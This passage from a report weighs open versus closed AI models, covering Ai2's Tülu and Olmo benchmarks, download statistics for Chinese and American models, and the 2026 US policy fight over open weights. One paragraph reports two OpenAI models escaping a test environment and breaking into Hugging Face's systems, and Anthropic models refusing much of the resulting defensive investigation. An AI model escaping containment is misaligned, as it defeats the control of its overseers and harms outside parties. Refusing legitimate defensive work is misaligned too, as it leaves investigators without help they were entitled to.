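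V3 also took less computation to run. It uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, while a model built on Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion, about 11 times as many. Hajishirzi called DeepSeek's engineering "very amazing" and said Ai2 engineers were studying its papers to see what they could reuse.

### How much of Tülu was open?

Contrary to some press reports, the public cannot replicate Tülu 3 405B from scratch, because Meta has not released the data or the full training code for its base model, Llama. Ai2 says on the model card that the size and composition of Llama's training data are unknown, and the European Open Source AI Index's *Tülu* entry also records that nothing is known about the data. Ai2 released everything it had added: the prompts, example answers and preference pairs, the code, and the versions of the model saved after each stage. Someone with enough chips could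 download Meta's weights and repeat the post-training.

By Farhadi's definition, only Tülu's post-training was fully open. Ai2 was mostly careful about this, calling Tülu the largest model trained with "a fully-open recipe". Tülu was still more open than V3, because DeepSeek kept both its pre-training and post-training data private.

Ai2's answer to DeepSeek was a good demonstration of open post-training, but the claim that it was independent of big technology companies is harder to defend. Meta paid for the pretraining, and its licence governs what people may do with Tülu. GPT-4o wrote many of the practice problems. According to the model card, some of the training material came from other companies' models, and Tülu is also subject to the terms of Google's Gemma and of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

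### Olmo 3

Ai2 could already avoid this dependence by pretraining its own models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes fully open models that Ai2 made by applying the Tülu recipe, including RLVR, to base models it had trained from scratch. However, they were much smaller than Llama 3.1 405B and did poorly at difficult mathematics.

Olmo 3, released on 20 November 2025, was a large improvement. It came in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion weights, and Ai2 published the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage from the start of pretraining. Its Think models reason at length, as R1 does. Three weeks later Ai2 released Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, after continuing reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips. That extension used nearly ten times as many chip-hours as Tülu 3 405B's whole RLVR stage. Ai2 had also expanded the training to include code and general conversation, where correct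 answers are harder to define. Hajishirzi had described this direction to Tech Brew early that year.

Ettinger and colleagues compared the new model with its predecessor and with Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size that also reasons at length.

| Test | OLMo 2 32B | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 49.2 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.9 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
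| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 10.6 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| IFEval | 85.8 | 93.8 | 86.5 |
| MMLU | 77.1 | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 36.4 | 57.5 | 67.3 |
| PopQA | 37.2 | 30.9 | 30.7 |

Olmo led Qwen on seven of the 16 tests in the comparison and trailed on nine. It did best in mathematics and following instructions, and fell furthest behind in advanced science. Ai2 had trained it on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen. These are again Ai2's own tests. But the result is more informative than Tülu's lead over V3, because Ai2 did all of Olmo's pretraining itself and outsiders can search the training data for test questions.

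"Olmo 3 proves that openness and performance can advance together," Farhadi said in a press release quoted by GeekWire. The evidence at this size supports him, because Olmo 3, a fully open model, came close to one of the best open-weight models. Its AIME 2024 score of 80.6 was also about the same as the 79.8 DeepSeek reported for the full R1, which has about 21 times as many weights.

The results do not show that Olmo matched R1 in general, because the only R1 model in Ettinger and colleagues' comparison was a 32-billion-weight version trained on the full model's answers. The full R1 scored higher on MMLU in DeepSeek's tests. Olmo's low PopQA score also suggests that its small size limited its knowledge of facts. Every model of about its size in the comparison scored below 38, while all the versions of Llama 3.1 405B scored above 52. Reinforcement learning can make a small model much better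 at reasoning, but it does little to teach the model facts it did not learn in pretraining. To match Tülu on PopQA, Ai2 would probably have had to pretrain a far larger model of its own.

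## Why did Farhadi say the United States needs open models?

Farhadi thought the United States would fall behind in AI unless its researchers shared their work. In February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, he told GeekWire that Ai2 was celebrating the moment as a "proof point that open source will win". If the country wanted to keep its edge, he said, "we have only one way, and that is to promote open approaches". He argued that however much money goes into AI, "without communal, global efforts, you're not going to be as fast."

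Farhadi claimed that open research moves faster than closed research, even when the closed side has more money, and that the United States will lose its lead if it doesn't work openly. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because the effort he had in mind was global. If American laboratories publish everything and research speeds up worldwide, that includes research in China. Farhadi therefore needs another reason to think the United States would gain more than its rivals from work that everyone can read.

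### The federal award and the ATOM Project

Farhadi put the point more strongly that August, when the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced their award to Ai2. "Fully-open AI is not just a preference — it's a necessity," he said in the NSF press release. He said the country needed open ecosystems in which millions of researchers and developers could improve the same systems. The foundation contributed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million for models trained on scientific data and literature. The foundation gave a narrower justification, saying that building and studying powerful models had become too expensive for university laboratories, which limited what academics could research.

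The White House had published its AI Action Plan the month before. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said in the same press release that the plan called for America to lead in open models, either open-source or open-weight, and for businesses and academics everywhere to treat them as "the global standard". Kratsios and Farhadi both supported open models, but on somewhat different terms. Kratsios accepted open-weight models, which Farhadi did not regard as open source. Kratsios also wanted the world to use American models, while Farhadi's argument in February was about how fast research moves.

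The ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) connects the two ideas by arguing that whoever shares a technology gains influence, because other people build their research and products around it. If most of the world's researchers work on American models, their improvements fit American models first. Nathan Lambert launched the campaign in August 2025, and Farhadi signed it along with the chief executive of Hugging Face and professors at Stanford and Berkeley.

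Lambert presented evidence that this advantage was moving to China. In August 2025, the leading American and Chinese open models each had about 300 million downloads from Hugging Face, but the Chinese total was growing faster. Models adapted from Alibaba's Qwen made up more than 40% of the new language models appearing there each month, while the share adapted from Meta's Llama had fallen from nearly 50% to 15% in about a year.

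The lead then grew quickly. Lambert and Brand (2026) counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026 in *The ATOM Report*, against 723 million for American ones. By February, 70% of new adaptations used a Chinese base model. Chinese models also handled more than 70% of the open-model text that passed through OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends developers' requests to many models.

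Download counts are a rough measure, as Lambert and Brand acknowledge. Automated systems download the same small model repeatedly, while a company that copies a large model to its own servers may be counted only once. The Chinese lead also depends heavily on one developer, Qwen, which accounts for 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads. Without Qwen, the Chinese total would be less than a third of the American one. But the adaptations and the OpenRouter traffic also suggest a shift to Chinese models, so the shift is probably real even if its exact size is uncertain.

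The ATOM Project called for several American laboratories, each with at least 10,000 leading chips. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for each of its chips. At that price, renting 10,000 chips for a year would cost about $175 million, more than Ai2's five-year award. The award could therefore pay for useful scientific models, but not for the national effort that Farhadi had endorsed.

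### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

The strongest public models are closed and American, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a ranking from 1 September with closed models in the first four places and open-weight models in the next four.

Several people have measured the gap by how long open-weight models take to match a closed model's earlier score. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), a survey Hugging Face published on 30 November, put it at two to five months, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI*, 2026). Mozilla estimated a little over four months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's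 Ergo, was 177 days behind. Hugging Face makes money from open models and Raschka signed the ATOM Project, but their estimates agree well with the others.

The gap between open and closed models varies widely by task. On a software engineering test that Ifeng described, Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, each solved 69% of the tasks, while Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 solved 70% and the leading model 74%. GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 per task, compared with $13.41 for Fable 5. On a test of scientific work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most open models scored below 10%. Science was Farhadi's main example of a field that needs open models, but it is also where scientists who use only open models currently lose the most performance.

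Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* gives some support to Farhadi's first claim. The essay, from a venture capital firm that backs startups using open models, points out that Chinese laboratories have come close to the frontier with far less capital and poorer access to chips. They publish their weights and often their methods, so each can learn from the others.

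Another explanation for their speed is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one and so avoids much of the cost of discovering how to make a model that good. In April 2026 Kratsios accused China of doing this to American laboratories on an "industrial scale". Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, notes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that some people doubt the accusations. But if the accusations are true, he writes, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". In that case their progress is partly a product of closed research and can't count fully as evidence for open research.

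The Chinese models are also a poor test of full openness. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open source requires. Olmo 3 is better evidence for Farhadi's version of openness. It performed nearly as well as a Qwen model of the same size, but well below frontier models.

Farhadi's remark that money without shared effort would be slower looks weaker, because the American companies that spend the most and share the least are still a few months ahead. He could reply that they would be further ahead if they shared, but nobody can test that.

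The second claim, that openness was the "only" way for the United States to keep its edge, has proved less accurate. Twenty-two months later, the country still has the best models, and it kept that lead with closed ones. But if "edge" means having the models that other people build on, Farhadi was right to worry. According to Lambert and Brand, the best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones in December 2024, two months before he spoke, and Chinese models took the lead in downloads the next summer. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, blames American laboratories for building in silos.

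American developers have begun to respond. Ifeng listed well-received autumn releases from Nvidia, Meta, Reflection and Thinking Machines, whose Inkling-2-Mini gained popularity on Hugging Face faster than any Western model before it. Most of these companies either have other products to sell or are trying to catch up with the leading laboratories. Foundation Capital's essay explains that the leaders are reluctant to release open models because they make their money by selling access, and they lose that income once anyone can host the weights. Chinese laboratories earn much less from access at home and have trouble selling to Western companies, so they lose less by publishing their models.

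### Sharing with rivals

If American laboratories publish their methods, Chinese ones can use them. Farhadi accepted this and saw it as an exchange. GeekWire reported that Ai2 was learning from DeepSeek's work and that parts of DeepSeek's approach had followed Ai2's, though the two probably developed their shared training method independently.

An exchange makes both sides faster, but it doesn't keep one of them ahead. Whether it hurts the leader depends on what gives it the lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it is mostly chips. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, he argued that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, because it can make few of its own. If he is right, publishing a training recipe gives away fairly little, since the country with more chips can do more with it. But then restricting chip sales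 would protect the lead more directly than openness would. If the lead comes mostly from know-how, publishing that know-how gives the lead away. In either case, openness seems unlikely to be the only way to stay ahead.

Farhadi's side has two good replies. The first is that secrecy doesn't work very well. Amodei himself says distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, so a closed laboratory protects a short lead while shutting out its own country's universities. The second is the ATOM Project's point about influence. Ifeng reported that at the latest editions of the three main machine-learning conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed models by three to one. Much of that research will be easiest to apply to the models it used, and those are increasingly Chinese. This gives China a real advantage, but it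 builds slowly and hasn't yet produced the best model.

### Why not just use Chinese models?

American researchers and companies can already download Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek for free, and many do. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service agent, and the makers of the programming tool Cursor built a model on a version of Kimi, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). In the first seven months of 2026, most of the American open releases with more than 100 billion weights were adaptations of Chinese models, the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Many of these adaptations only compressed a model or converted it to run on particular chips, so the figure overstates how much American developers rely on Chinese models for new work, but it does show how few large models they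 were training from scratch and releasing openly.

Advocates of American models worry first about problems they can't see. The ATOM Project mentions possible backdoors, insecure generated code and censored answers. It also points out that much of the research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards used Qwen models, whose private training data may contain the test questions. When Ai2 (2025) announced the federal award, it wrote that people can't inspect models built on closed data well enough to trust them in high-stakes uses.

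These are good reasons to want a fully open model, but not necessarily an American one. Meta is a US company, but researchers who have only the weights of its Muse Glimmer model face the same problem with hidden data. Mozilla's report describes a model that a public consortium in Switzerland released with its weights, data and training code. An American scientist could inspect that model as easily as Ai2's.

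The case for *American* models therefore rests more on the risk of relying on Chinese ones. Reuters reported that opponents of China in Washington fear Beijing wants US companies to become reliant on its models. This risk is smaller than with a closed service because a downloaded copy keeps working, but the copy will go out of date. If Chinese developers stopped publishing models, or kept their best ones private, American users would have to use an open model that is currently about three months further behind, or pay for a closed one.

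Users can limit some of the risks. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs the few Chinese models it uses only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate. Thomson Reuters, which owns the news agency, said it had substantially retrained Qwen to meet its own standards and ran it entirely on its own infrastructure. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, replied that some risks remain even then. He is probably right about backdoors, since a company that can't see how a model was trained may not know what to look for.

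An American alternative also needs funding. Foundation Capital proposed spending $10 billion a year in public money for five years, divided among ten university-led projects. Each project would receive about 33 times as much per year as Ai2's award provides, but the firm still didn't expect any of them to reach the absolute frontier.

### Weights that no one can recall

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model can restrict it or switch it off. Once people have downloaded an open model's weights, the developer can do neither, and users can strip out the safeguards. This objection is much stronger against the frontier-level open models that the ATOM Project wants the United States to build than against small models like most of Ai2's.

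The argument became urgent in July 2026, when Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which performed close to the best American models. On 20 July, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) described a renewed effort to keep US companies away from Chinese models, with cybersecurity as the stated reason. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relayed an Axios report that officials had several options short of a ban, including limiting government purchases and issuing security warnings. The Commerce Department had also considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to use their technology.

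Four days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It had 25 signatories at first and soon had more than 200, including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. OpenAI and Google signed the day after it appeared. Ai2 is not among the signatories. Farhadi was working for Microsoft by then, but only organisations signed the letter, so Microsoft's signature isn't evidence of his own view.

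NVIDIA's letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". It argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. It adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The letter asks for less than Farhadi did. It defends open weights and calls for investment in shared datasets, but it doesn't ask developers to publish their own training data.

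An incident that same month helped their case. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, Anthropic's models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like carrying one out. The investigators turned to a version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). This is only one case, and a closed-model company could fix the problem by giving trusted defenders fuller access. But the defenders needed help at once, and they could use the open model.

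Anthropic did not sign. In his statement on 27 July, Amodei said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He thought banning American businesses from using them would do little for security, because those businesses are not the likely attackers. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released.

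His main disagreement with the letter was over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology it would not, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. This is a serious problem for Farhadi's argument that a threat is less dangerous when millions of experts can work on it. The argument works well for software, where one person can write a fix and everyone else can install it within days, but less well for biology, where someone still has to manufacture and deliver a vaccine even if a million people know how to make it.

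Both sides had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells more chips when more companies train and run their own. Foundation Capital said in an essay that Anthropic's three requests amounted to "something close" to a ban. That overstates their effect, since Amodei would leave less capable models alone, but equal tests could still be harder on open models. A closed model might pass because its safeguards block dangerous requests, while an open one would probably have to be safe with its safeguards removed. Amodei said research on new training methods might help with this, and that whether open models pose more risk should be settled by testing. That seems better than relying on either side's general prediction, though he acknowledged that it would need China's cooperation to work.

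The government had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open models by late November. Mozilla's chief technology officer wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", and Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, confirmed in mid-October that the government had not put any Chinese open-model company on the Entity List over distillation. In November, officials instead issued rules to restrict China's remote access to advanced American processors (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

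Reuters reported the same month that the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a milder measure, which would require American companies to disclose when they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. A federal website had itself used a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to help people search proposed regulations.
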